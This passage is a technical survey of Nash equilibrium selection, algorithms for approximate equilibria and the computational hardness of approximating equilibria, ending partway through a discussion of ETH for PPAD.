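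Unlike payoff dominance, risk dominance depends only on the players' best responses. If we subtract 3 from each player's payoffs whenever the other player hunts stag, no best response changes. But two stag hunters now get 1 each while two hare hunters still get 2 each, so the hare equilibrium becomes payoff dominant. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave priority to payoff dominance, though they admitted their reasons were open to question.

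Van Damme and Hans Carlsson developed an independent argument for risk dominance based on slight uncertainty about the payoffs. Suppose hunting hare earns x if the other player also hunts hare and x + 1 if the other hunts stag, so that x = 2 gives the table above. If x is above 3, hare is better whatever the other player does. Suppose also that each player observes x with a small independent error. A player who observes a value just below 3 must then allow for about an even chance that the other has observed a value above 3 and will hunt hare. At those odds, stag earns about 2 and hare about x + 1/2, so this player hunts hare too.

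The same reasoning applies to slightly lower values, and so on down to x = 3/2, where the two actions tie. A similar argument works upwards from x = 0, below which stag is always better. So at x = 2 both players hunt hare, however small the errors are.

This agreement between approaches does not extend to larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, compare four selection rules in games where each hunter can take a safe payoff x or join a hunt. Suppose the hunt pays 1 to each hunter if all join and nothing otherwise. With two hunters, all four rules select the hunt when x is below 1/2. With three, their formulas give cut-offs of 0.5, 0.38 (Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance), 0.33 (the argument from noisy observation) and 0.25. At x = 0.35, risk dominance therefore selects the hunt, while the argument from noisy observation selects the safe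 payoff.

People also don't reliably follow either criterion. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which subjects often failed to coordinate on the equilibrium that was better for everyone. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports another experiment, in which only half the subjects chose the strategy favoured by both payoff and risk dominance.

### The tracing procedure

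Harsanyi proposed a different approach in 1975, the tracing procedure, which starts from beliefs and ends at an equilibrium. Each player begins with a prior, which is a guess about how the others will play. For t between 0 and 1, the player's payoff from an action is

t × (payoff against the others' actual strategies) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the prior).

At t = 0, each player plays a best response to the prior. The procedure follows this equilibrium along a continuous path until t = 1, where the payoffs are those of the real game.

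In the running example, suppose each player's prior gives the other's actions equal probability. The players start at row 2 and column 2. At t = 1/3, row 3 becomes as good as row 2, and the row player shifts probability from row 2 to row 3 until, at (0, 2/9, 7/9), the two columns are equally good for the column player. From then on both players mix, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/(6t). This probability reaches 1/3 at t = 1, so the path ends at the lower mixed equilibrium.

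Other priors can lead to a different equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose player 1 initially gives player 2 a probability of 0.8 of hunting stag, and player 2 gives player 1 a probability of 0.5. Player 1 starts with stag and player 2 with hare. At t = 1/6, player 1 switches to hare, so both end up hunting hare. If player 2 initially gave player 1 a probability of 0.65 instead, player 2 would switch to stag at t = 1/21, while player 1 was still hunting stag, and both would end up hunting stag.

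Harsanyi and Selten therefore also needed a rule for the prior. To compare two equilibria, they assume that a player's confidence in the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the player responds optimally to it. In the stag hunt, a player hunts stag only if their confidence in the stag equilibrium is above 2/3, so the prior gives stag a probability of 1/3. Both players then hunt hare from the start, which agrees with risk dominance. According to van Damme, the procedure gives a single answer for almost all priors, and a variant with a logarithmic penalty on small probabilities covers the remaining cases.

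Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium selected by the tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, even for two players. In their proof, the simple game pays each player 1 for a particular action and 0 for any other. The real game encodes a path from End-of-Line, as in their proof for the Lemke–Howson algorithm. A pair of actions works as a switch between two maps that the game can simulate, one with an obvious fixed point when the switch is off and one that contains the path when it is on. As the switch gradually turns on, the equilibrium moves along the path to its end.

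An equilibrium can disappear as t rises, and t must then fall for a while for the path to continue. Goldberg and colleagues constructed cases in which t reverses direction exponentially many times. They also proved PSPACE-completeness for three later path-following algorithms that start from uniform priors.

Quantal response, in which players choose better actions more often but make errors, defines another path. It starts at uniform play and leads to an equilibrium as the errors vanish. Kontogiannis and colleagues note that for almost every game this path ends at an equilibrium of index +1. In the running example, this leaves both the pure equilibrium and the lower mixed equilibrium as candidates.

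These are worst-case results, and researchers still develop path-following methods. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025), for example, extends Harsanyi's procedure to game trees with any number of players.

### Whether players need a rule

The case for a universal selection rule goes back to Nash, who argued for equilibrium partly on the ground that "a rational prediction should be unique". If a theory lists three equilibria, the row player cannot learn from it whether to choose row 1 or to mix rows 2 and 3. Gilboa and Zemel imagine players who read their strategies in a "game theory guide". If the guide listed several equilibria without recommending one, two readers could both follow it and still end up with the mismatch at the start of this section.

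Harsanyi and Selten wanted the choice of equilibrium to depend only on the game's mathematical structure. In a symmetric game, such a rule must treat the players alike, which can leave them all worse off. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Each gets 3 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite and 0 for missing each other. The only equilibrium that treats them alike has each going to their own favourite with probability 3/4. Each then expects a payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 they would get by always meeting at the other's favourite.

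Real friends would phone each other, or go where they went last time. On this view, game theory need not select the equilibrium, because convention, communication and history usually do. Drivers, for example, follow a convention about which side of the road to use rather than comparing risks. Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points extends the idea to players who cannot talk but notice the same obvious solution.

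Communication works well for the friends because someone who announces a café wants to go there if the other believes it. Robert Aumann pointed out that it is less convincing in the stag hunt. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 3 instead of 2 if the other hunts stag, so players would promise to hunt stag whether or not they meant it, and the promise gives the listener no reason to change their mind.

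Convention and history also don't help strangers playing a new game, which is where a universal rule would be most useful. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, see no remedy for multiple equilibria that is both principled and feasible to compute. An arbitrary remedy may be enough in practice, though. Two programs that run the same deterministic solver on the same payoff table, with the same first label, will find the same equilibrium. The choice of label may favour one player, but once both expect it, neither gains by using another.

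## Fast algorithms for approximate equilibria

Polynomial-time algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium of any two-player game, but their guaranteed error is large. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) proved the best guarantee so far. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than about 0.3095 on average by changing strategy. A sampling method can reach any smaller positive error, but it takes more than polynomial time.

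### What "approximate" can mean

A pair of strategies can be close to equilibrium because the players' regrets are small, because every action they use is nearly a best response, or because the probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. In the running example, with payoffs divided by 6, the uniform strategies x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and y = (1/2, 1/2) score differently on each measure.

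- **Regret:** the larger regret is 1/18, or about 0.056, as we saw.
- **Well-supported:** rows 1 and 3 fall short of row 2 by 1/12, so the stricter condition holds only from ε = 0.083.
- **Distance:** in every exact equilibrium, at least one probability differs from these by 1/3 or more.

A pair of strategies with very small regrets can be converted into a well-supported equilibrium. Suppose both regrets are at most ε²/8. For each player, the conversion moves the probability on every action that falls short of the best by more than ε/2 to a best response. Regret is the probability-weighted average of the shortfalls, so the probability moved is at most ε/4. The payoff gap between any two of the opponent's actions then changes by at most ε/2, so every action still in use is within ε of the best. But even for ε = 0.9, the conversion needs regrets of at most about 0.1, which no known polynomial-time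 algorithm guarantees.

Small regret does not ensure a small distance, as we saw with the player who always takes a payoff of 0.999 when 1 is available.

### How large an error of 0.3 is

A regret of 0.3 is 30% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the table, or 1.8 on the running example's original scale of 0 to 6. Blind randomising passes this test easily, as do five of the six mismatched pairs of equilibrium strategies from the section on zero-sum games. The sixth, the lower mixed row strategy against column 1, fails with a regret of 0.39.

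One extreme payoff can make the guarantee useless. Suppose we add to the example a fourth row that always gives the row player −94. The row player's payoffs now span 100 points, so an error of 0.3 allows a regret of 30, but any choice among the original three rows has a regret of at most 6. This is another reason to delete dominated actions, such as the new row, first.

### Two best responses and an error of 1/2

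In 2006 Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis showed how to guarantee an error of 3/4. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered this to 1/2 in the same year with a very simple algorithm:

1. Pick any row i.
2. Find column j, the column player's best response to row i.
3. Find row k, the row player's best response to column j.

The row player then mixes rows i and k equally, and the column player always plays column j.

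The guarantee follows from bounding each player's regret. The row player earns the average of aᵢⱼ and aₖⱼ, and the best available payoff is aₖⱼ, so the regret is (aₖⱼ − aᵢⱼ)/2, which is at most 1/2. The column player faces rows i and k half the time each. Switching from column j cannot gain anything against row i and gains at most 1 against row k, so the average gain is at most 1/2.

Here is the algorithm on the running example, with regrets on the 0-to-1 scale.

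| Starting row | Column j | Row k | Row player's regret | Column player's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Starting from row 3, the row player mixes rows 1 and 3 equally against column 1. This earns 1.5 on the original scale, while row 1 alone earns 3. Starting from row 1 gives the pure equilibrium. It makes sense to try every row and keep the best result, since each attempt reads only one row of B and one column of A. In a game with a thousand actions per player, each attempt reads 2,000 of the two million payoffs.

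Daskalakis and colleagues note that the algorithm amounts to about three steps of Lemke–Howson. But it uses at most two actions per player, which limits how much any refinement could improve it. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou point out in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 unless it considers supports of more than about log n actions. Their own algorithm considers such supports and guarantees an error of about 0.382.

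### Starting from a zero-sum game

Linear programs produce strategies with large supports, and zero-sum games are a convenient source of these programs. In *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, Bosse, Byrka and Markakis use this approach to find a 0.382-approximate equilibrium, then adjust the method to reach 0.364.

The simpler version begins by solving the zero-sum game with payoff matrix A − B, in which the row player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the column player's. Let (x, y) be the solution, and let g be the larger of the two players' regrets at (x, y) in the original game. If g is at most 0.382, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, suppose the row player has the larger regret, exchanging the players if necessary.

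Let r be the row player's best response to y. Switching from x to r raises the row player's payoff by g. Because x is optimal in the zero-sum game, the switch cannot raise the row player's payoff minus the column player's, so the column player's payoff must also rise by at least g. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the column player now receives at least g and has a regret of at most 1 − g. The row player has no regret.

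Finally, the column player moves probability d from y to a best response to r. This lowers the column player's regret to at most (1 − d)(1 − g) and raises the row player's to at most d. The two bounds are equal at d = (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is below (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 whenever g exceeds that threshold.

### Descending on the larger regret

Tsaknakis and Spirakis (2008), in *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, treat the larger of the two regrets as a quantity to minimise. It is zero exactly at the equilibria. If one player's strategy is fixed, a linear program can find the other player's strategy that minimises it. Minimising over both strategies at once is much harder, so their algorithm moves downhill in steps:

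1. If the regrets differ, use a linear program to change the strategy of the player with the larger regret, until that regret is as low as possible without falling below the other player's.
2. Use another linear program to find the direction in which the larger regret falls fastest.
3. Move in that direction as far as it helps, and return to step 1.

The descent ends near a stationary point, where no direction lowers the larger regret at a positive rate, but that regret may still be high. In the game below, the second action is better for each player whatever the other does, so row 2, column 2 is the only equilibrium.

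| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 1/2, 0 | 1, 1 |

At row 1, column 1, both players have a regret of 1/2. Suppose the row player moves a small probability p to row 2 and the column player moves q to column 2. The regrets become (1 − p)(1 + q)/2 and (1 − q)(1 + p)/2. For small p and q, these are about (1 − p + q)/2 and (1 − q + p)/2. Their average is 1/2, so one player's regret can fall only if the other's rises, which makes the point stationary. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2021) note in *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* that a stationary point by itself guarantees nothing better than 1/2.

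Tsaknakis and Spirakis get a better guarantee by using more of the linear program's output. At a stationary point (x, y) where both regrets equal g, the dual solution gives a best response w to y, a best response z to x, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. In every direction, ρ times the rate of change of the row player's regret plus (1 − ρ) times that of the column player's is at least zero, so no direction lowers both regrets to first order.

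Suppose only the column player moves, towards z. The column player's regret falls at rate g. If w earns λ more than x does against z, the row player's regret changes at rate λ − g. Stationarity then requires

ρ(λ − g) − (1 − ρ)g ≥ 0, which simplifies to λ ≥ g/ρ.

So w earns at least g/ρ against z, and likewise z earns at least g/(1 − ρ) against w. A bad stationary point therefore comes with a pair of strategies that do well against each other. If ρ = 1/2, both players earn at least 2g from (w, z), so neither has regret above 1 − 2g. For any g, at least one of g and 1 − 2g is at most 1/3. In the small game above, w and z are row 2 and column 2, the exact equilibrium.

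When ρ is not 1/2, one player has a weaker payoff guarantee and may have a larger regret at (w, z). If this is the row player, the column player can mix some of y back into z. This reduces the row player's regret, because w is a best response to y, but increases the column player's regret somewhat. In the worst case, w and z guarantee payoffs of only about 0.58 and 0.81 against each other, and the error is 0.3393.

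The guarantee is stronger for some games. If the players' payoffs add up to the same number in every cell, as in a zero-sum game, a stationary point is an exact equilibrium. If they never add up to more than 1, each player's regret at a stationary point is at most 1/4.

### From 1/3 to 0.30954

The table lists the best errors that polynomial-time algorithms have guaranteed for all two-player games. The last three include an additional error, which the user can make as small as they like by allowing a longer running time.

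| Error | First appeared | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2006 | Search of very small supports |
| 0.5 | 2006 | Two best responses |
| 0.382 | 2007 | Search that includes larger supports |
| 0.364 | 2007 | Zero-sum game, then mixing |
| 0.3393 | 2007 | Descent, then mixing |
| 1/3 | 2022 | Same descent, with an extra best response |
| 0.30954 | October 2026 | Same descent, with extra linear programs |

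Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached a 1/3-approximate equilibrium by also using a player's best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's stationary and dual strategies (y and z when the row player is responding).

A sharper analysis could not lower the worst-case bounds for these algorithms. Chen and colleagues constructed a 3-by-3 game in which the algorithm of Tsaknakis and Spirakis can end with a regret of exactly 0.3393, and they proved that 1/3 is the true worst case of its successor. Such failures are rare in practice. In most of the larger hard games they generated, a small nudge away from the bad stationary point led the descent to a much better one. Two simple learning methods also achieved regrets far below 0.3393 on these games. Users can quickly compute the regrets of the actual output instead of relying on the worst-case bound.

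Li and Li keep the descent and change what follows it. Their main addition is a linear program that fixes one player's strategy and chooses the other's to make the *larger* regret as small as possible. A best response, by contrast, takes only one player's payoff into account. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the descent to get the stationary strategies x and y and the dual strategies w and z.
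2. Fix w and solve the linear program for the column player. Its dual solution supplies a new strategy for the row player. Do the same with z fixed and the players exchanged.
3. Repeat step 2 with the two new dual strategies in place of w and z.
4. Find the best pair of strategies in which the row player mixes x and w and the column player mixes y and z.
5. Steps 2 to 4 have produced five pairs. Return the one with the smallest larger regret.

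Each linear program in steps 2 and 3 gives an inequality that involves both players' payoffs and holds for every strategy of the player whose strategy was not fixed. The proof can therefore substitute strategies from one step into the inequalities of another. If all five pairs had a regret above some r, combining the inequalities would eliminate the payoffs and strategies and leave conditions on five numbers. Computer checks in exact arithmetic show that no five numbers meet these conditions if r is above 0.30954. The true worst case may be lower, since nobody has found a game in which the algorithm does this badly.

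OpenAI's AI system Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms, developed the proof and wrote the programs that check it. The work began with an email from Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reported a guarantee 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3. According to Li and Li, the proof is already more complex than "what we can reliably handle through unaided human reasoning". They spent a long time with Codex trying to get below 0.3, but the proofs became too complicated to complete.

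Tsaknakis and Spirakis expected that getting below 1/3 would probably take a radically different approach, perhaps a randomised one. The new algorithm is deterministic and starts with their descent procedure.

### Symmetric games

In symmetric games, such as the stag hunt, both players have the same actions and each earns aᵢⱼ for playing i against j. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives a slightly better guarantee for these games. Its algorithm can reach any error above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, with both players using the same strategy. As of late October 2026, no better guarantee had appeared for symmetric games or for two-player games in general.

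Their algorithm uses only zero-sum games, without descent. In the first game, one player picks two actions i and j, the other picks an action k, and the second player pays the first player aᵢₖ − aₖⱼ. The value of this game is v.

The second player's optimal strategy x keeps the average payment to at most v. The best response to x therefore earns at most v more than x earns against any action, including against x itself. If both players of the original game use x, each has regret at most v.

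Let a and b be the distributions of i and j in the first player's optimal strategy. For every action k, a earns at least v more against k than k earns against b. Drawing k from a shows that a earns at least v more against itself than against b, and drawing k from b shows that a earns at least v more against b than b earns against itself. So a earns at least 2v against itself, and its regret is at most 1 − 2v. Since at least one of v and 1 − 2v is at most 1/3, this already matches the older guarantee.

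Jaillet and Farina improve on it by repairing the strategy a in small steps, with a target error of ε. Each step lists the actions that are nearly best against the current strategy and solves a zero-sum game restricted to them. If the row player has a strategy that guarantees 1 − ε in that game, the algorithm stops, because that strategy has a regret of at most ε when both players use it. Otherwise, the column player has a strategy that holds every listed action to 1 − ε or less. Mixing a little of this strategy into the current one reduces the gain from the most profitable deviations. One repair brings the error down to 0.323, and thirteen bring it to 0.3.

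### Guarantees for well-supported equilibria

The algorithm with two best responses gives no useful guarantee for well-supported equilibria, because row i may be a terrible reply to column j and still have probability 1/2. Daskalakis and colleagues showed how to find a well-supported 5/6-equilibrium with at most three actions per player if a conjecture about directed graphs was true. The conjecture was that every such graph has either a cycle of at most three vertices or a set of three vertices that no single vertex points to. *Large Supports are Required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (2015) disproved it, even with three replaced by any other fixed number. For any ε below 1 and any fixed support size, some games have no well-supported ε-equilibrium with supports that small.

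Algorithms that allow larger supports have done better. The guarantee improved from 2/3 to 0.6608 and then to 0.6528. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) improved it to 1/2. A user who wants every action played with positive probability to be an approximate best response must therefore accept a guarantee of 1/2 rather than 0.30954.

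### Sampling from an equilibrium

For errors below these guarantees, the main general result is in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003), which shows that every game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. For a game with n actions per player, the lists need only about (log n)/ε² entries. In the running example, the lists "rows 2, 3, 3" and "columns 1, 2, 2" reproduce the lower mixed equilibrium exactly.

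The proof imagines drawing the lists from an exact equilibrium (x, y). Draw k rows from x and k columns from y, all independently. A row's payoff against the column list is then an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected value is the row's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, such an average misses its expected value by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are n rows and n columns, so the chance that any of them misses by this much is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This is below 1 if

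k > 2 ln(4n)/ε².

Some pair of lists must then have no misses. Every row on the row player's list was a best response in the original equilibrium. Its payoff has fallen by at most ε/2, and no other row's payoff has risen by more than ε/2, so it is within ε of the best. The same is true of the columns, so the lists form an ε-equilibrium, and even a well-supported one.

An algorithm can use this result without knowing the equilibrium, by trying every pair of lists of length k and computing the regrets of each pair. This takes time n^(O(log n/ε²)), which for a fixed ε grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the hypothesis called ETH for PPAD holds, no algorithm can be much faster once ε is a small enough constant.

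Lipton and colleagues count the possible misses more loosely, which gives k = 12 ln n/ε². With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each list then has about 8,300 entries, compared with 1,659 under the count above. Both lengths exceed the number of actions. Each player has over 10⁷⁵⁰ lists of 1,659 entries but only about 10³⁰¹ possible supports, so it would be quicker to try every support and find an exact equilibrium. Even at ε = 0.3, close to what Li and Li achieve with descent and a few extra linear programs, each player has more than 10²²⁰ lists to try.

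The theorem is most useful for showing that players can always come close to equilibrium with strategies that are simple to describe, and earn almost what they would in the exact equilibrium. If they care only about those payoffs and can sign a binding treaty, lists of 5/ε² entries are enough, however many actions the game has. The sampling argument also works for any fixed number of players.

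## How small the error can be made

For a two-player game with N actions per player, polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an error of about 0.3095, and sampling reaches any fixed error above zero in time N^(O(log N)). One might hope for a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed error, even if the power of N grows as the error shrinks. Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, describes a 2016 theorem that probably rules this out. If End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time (the hypothesis called ETH for PPAD), then there is a constant ε above zero for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes time

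N^((log N)^(1−o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. This almost matches the sampling method.

The theorem does not give a value for ε. For errors between ε and 0.3095, no polynomial-time algorithm is known, but there is also no good evidence against one, so an error of 0.1 might still be achievable in polynomial time.

### A fixed error is probably not PPAD-complete

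The PPAD-completeness result for two-player games, which covers errors of one over a polynomial in N, probably does not extend to a fixed ε such as 0.01, because the sampling method is too fast. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turned every End-of-Line instance of size n into a game with nᶜ actions per player, for some constant c. Sampling would solve the game in time 2^(O((log n)²)), and the solution would give the end of a path. Every problem in PPAD would then have an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. For n equal to a million, (log₂ n)² is only about 400, while the exponent for a search through all the vertices could be many thousands.

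A hardness proof for a fixed error therefore needs a much larger game, of size about N = 2^(√n). Then N^(log N) is 2ⁿ, so any method much faster than sampling would solve End-of-Line in much less than 2ⁿ steps.

### Many players

The obstacle disappears when there are many players. Rubinstein (2015) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Such a game with m players can be described in about m lines, but even a coarse grid of strategies has exponentially many combinations to try. If the input were the full payoff table, which has 2ᵐ cells, a search of that size would count as fast.

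Chen, Deng and Teng's earlier proof could not reach a constant error because of a weakness in its continuous map. Like the three-dimensional map in the section on hardness, that map has solutions only where all the kinds of push meet. But in d dimensions, where only the d upward pushes meet in equal proportions, each coordinate rises by just 1/d of a normal push, so with an error of about 1/d, such a point is indistinguishable from a solution. Rubinstein used a different map, due to Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis, that does not have this weakness.

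For graphical games with many players and two actions each, we know exactly how small the error can be before the problem becomes hard. In these games, each player's payoff depends on only a few others, but need not be a sum of separate two-player payoffs. If every player mixes the two actions equally, the error is at most 1/2. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that finding an approximate equilibrium with any fixed error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard.

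Even with two players, the difficulty depends on how we measure error. If we measure a player's possible gain from switching strategies relative to that player's own payoff, rather than to the range of payoffs in the table, finding an approximate equilibrium with constant error is PPAD-complete, even when all payoffs are positive.

### From many players to two

The lawyer construction from the section on hardness turns a many-player game into a two-player one, but it loses too much accuracy. Suppose each of two lawyers represents 10,000 clients, and each client plays against three of the other lawyer's clients. If each lawyer picks one client at random, the chance that the two play each other is 3 in 10,000. A client's regret therefore has almost no effect on the lawyer's, so an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game with constant error gives no information about the clients.

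*Birthday repetition* solves this by letting each lawyer speak for a block of 100 clients. Two random blocks contain three pairs of opponents on average, since each of the 30,000 pairs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling inside them. The name comes from the birthday paradox, in which a small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday. However, a lawyer now needs a separate action for every combination of the clients' choices, which is 2¹⁰⁰ actions per block. With m clients per lawyer and blocks of √m, the two-player game has roughly 2^(√m) actions, which is the size required for the argument.

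A lawyer's regret is an average over blocks, so it can be small even if a few per cent of the clients are playing terribly. The method therefore needs a many-player game that stays hard when a small fraction of the players may do anything, but the 2015 theorem covers only the case where every player has a small regret.

Rubinstein got around this in the 2016 proof by replacing birthday repetition with error-correcting codes and other tools from the study of checkable proofs. In a code, the valid strings are so far apart that one can recover the intended string even if some of its symbols are changed. A checker for an NP problem can reject a string that is far from every valid one, but a PPAD problem always has a solution, so the proof can't rely on rejection. The 2016 proof encodes the path in a continuous map that moves points in the same default direction whenever they are far from the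 encoded path. These points cannot be fixed points, so the map doesn't have to decode them.

The proof also shows that, for some constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies at which all but a fraction δ of the players have a regret of at most ε. Each player in these games has two actions, and a small program computes the payoffs. However, a payoff may depend on every player's action, so one cannot split these games into blocks as above.

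### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that a similar result holds for much simpler systems. They named it after the PCP theorem, which implies that in certain problems where all the constraints can be satisfied, it is NP-hard to satisfy even most of them.

The constraints here are the gates of a generalised circuit, which do the same kinds of arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1 as the gates made of players. Each value is the output of exactly one gate, and the circuit may contain cycles. A gate is satisfied if its output is off by at most a tolerance τ. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture that, for some constants τ between 0 and 1/4 and γ between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy at least (1 − γ)d gates of a given circuit with d gates. The problem is conjectured to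 be hard even if each value enters at most two gates.

An equivalent form uses Pure-Circuit, in which each value is 0, 1 or "undefined". NOT and OR gates work as usual when their inputs are definite, but setting every value to undefined would satisfy them all. The third gate, PURIFY, prevents this. It copies a definite input to both of its outputs, and if the input is undefined, at least one output must still be definite. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) assumes this form to prove hardness at a constant error for games that move between states. For errors of one over a polynomial, it needs no such assumption. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) does the same for markets in which people buy chances of receiving a good.

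To get a lower bound on running time as well, the reduction from End-of-Line must be *quasilinear*, meaning it increases the size of the problem only by logarithmic factors. If it squared the size, from n to n², birthday repetition would produce a game with about 2ⁿ actions. Writing down the game would already take that long, so the argument would give no lower bound. With a quasilinear reduction and ETH for PPAD, birthday repetition proves Rubinstein's lower bound.

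OpenAI released a proof of the quasilinear version on 6 October 2026 in the preprint *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Only some of the results in that collection have computer-checked proofs, and other papers from the same month still assume the statement. Given the theorem, the hardness results for markets and Markov games depend only on PPAD being hard, and the running-time results depend only on ETH for PPAD.

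### How much error a circuit can absorb

The conjecture is that some constants work, but it doesn't specify which. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) settles this for the case where every gate must be satisfied. The problem is PPAD-complete for every constant tolerance below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant tolerance of 1/6 or more. Previously, hardness was known only up to 1/10, and the only known algorithm, setting every value to 1/2, needed a tolerance of at least 1/2.

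The hardness proof builds Pure-Circuit's gates out of ordinary ones. The hard part is PURIFY, which takes twelve gates. At one point, these compare two values that would be 1 apart if all the gates were exact. With a tolerance of ε, errors can reduce the gap to 1 − 5ε. A comparison is reliable only when the gap is larger than ε, so the construction needs 1 − 5ε > ε, or ε < 1/6.

The algorithm for a tolerance of exactly 1/6 uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6, since every number between 0 and 1 is within 1/6 of one of them. Every variable starts at 1/3, marked as unresolved, and the algorithm then repeatedly updates the outputs of the gates. The output of a subtraction gate may have to fall and later rise again, so the algorithm also records how far it has narrowed down each variable. This record has seven possible states and only becomes more definite, so no variable changes more than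 three times. A comparison gate keeps the first answer its inputs force, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later changes never force the opposite answer.

They also show that the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture cannot be true for a large fraction of failures, unless PPAD is easy. For any fixed tolerance, a polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy all but slightly more than one fifth of the gates. It compares two sets of values:

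- **All zeros**, apart from constants. Every gate with two varying inputs accepts this, so the failures are all among the gates with at most one varying input.
- **A divided circuit.** Giving up on about a quarter of the gates with two varying inputs breaks the circuit into small pieces, and exhaustive search solves each piece.

Let a be the number of failures for the all-zeros values and b the number for the divided circuit. Ignoring small terms, a + 4b is at most the total number of gates, so the smaller of a and b is at most a fifth of that total. For Pure-Circuit with each value entering exactly one gate, the corresponding limit is one eighth. Nobody has proved hardness for a specific fraction close to these limits.

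The limit of 1/6 applies to gates, not to regret. The same algorithm still improves some guarantees for games. In polymatrix games with two actions per player, it finds a 0.191-equilibrium, while the previous best guarantee was 0.2.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

The original exponential time hypothesis (ETH) says that for some c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), both with computer-checked proofs. Rubinstein's theorem doesn't assume ETH, but a well-known result about *good* equilibria does.

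The sampling method can also find an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best at any equilibrium, again in N^(O(log N)) time. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, showed that this running time is nearly optimal if ETH holds. They turn a formula with n variables into a two-player game with about 2^(√n) actions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1 per player; otherwise, the average payoff at every ε-equilibrium is below some constant less than 1. An algorithm that found a nearly best equilibrium much faster than sampling could therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

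Since such an algorithm now exists, this no longer counts against a faster method. But *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. The reduction is still valid, so a *polynomial-time* method for finding nearly the best equilibrium would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√n) steps. The new 3-SAT algorithm is much slower, with an exponent on the order of n log log n/√(log n). If 3-SAT needs 2^(n^(1−o(1))) steps, which is still possible, the same calculation gives almost the old lower bound.

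Hazan and Krauthgamer gave earlier evidence that does not involve ETH. They showed that finding nearly the best equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a small group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph. The best known methods for finding such a group take time n^(O(log n)) on a graph with n vertices. The drawback is that this evidence assumes random instances are hard, and they are often easier than the worst ones.

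### Does ETH for PPAD survive?

Whether the new algorithm contradicts ETH for PPAD depends on how one measures the size of an End-of-Line instance. Rubinstein takes n to be the size of the circuits S and P, and the hypothesis is that End-of-Line takes time 2^(Ω̃(n)). The tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count, so the time only has to be at least 2^(n/(log n)ᵏ) for some constant k.

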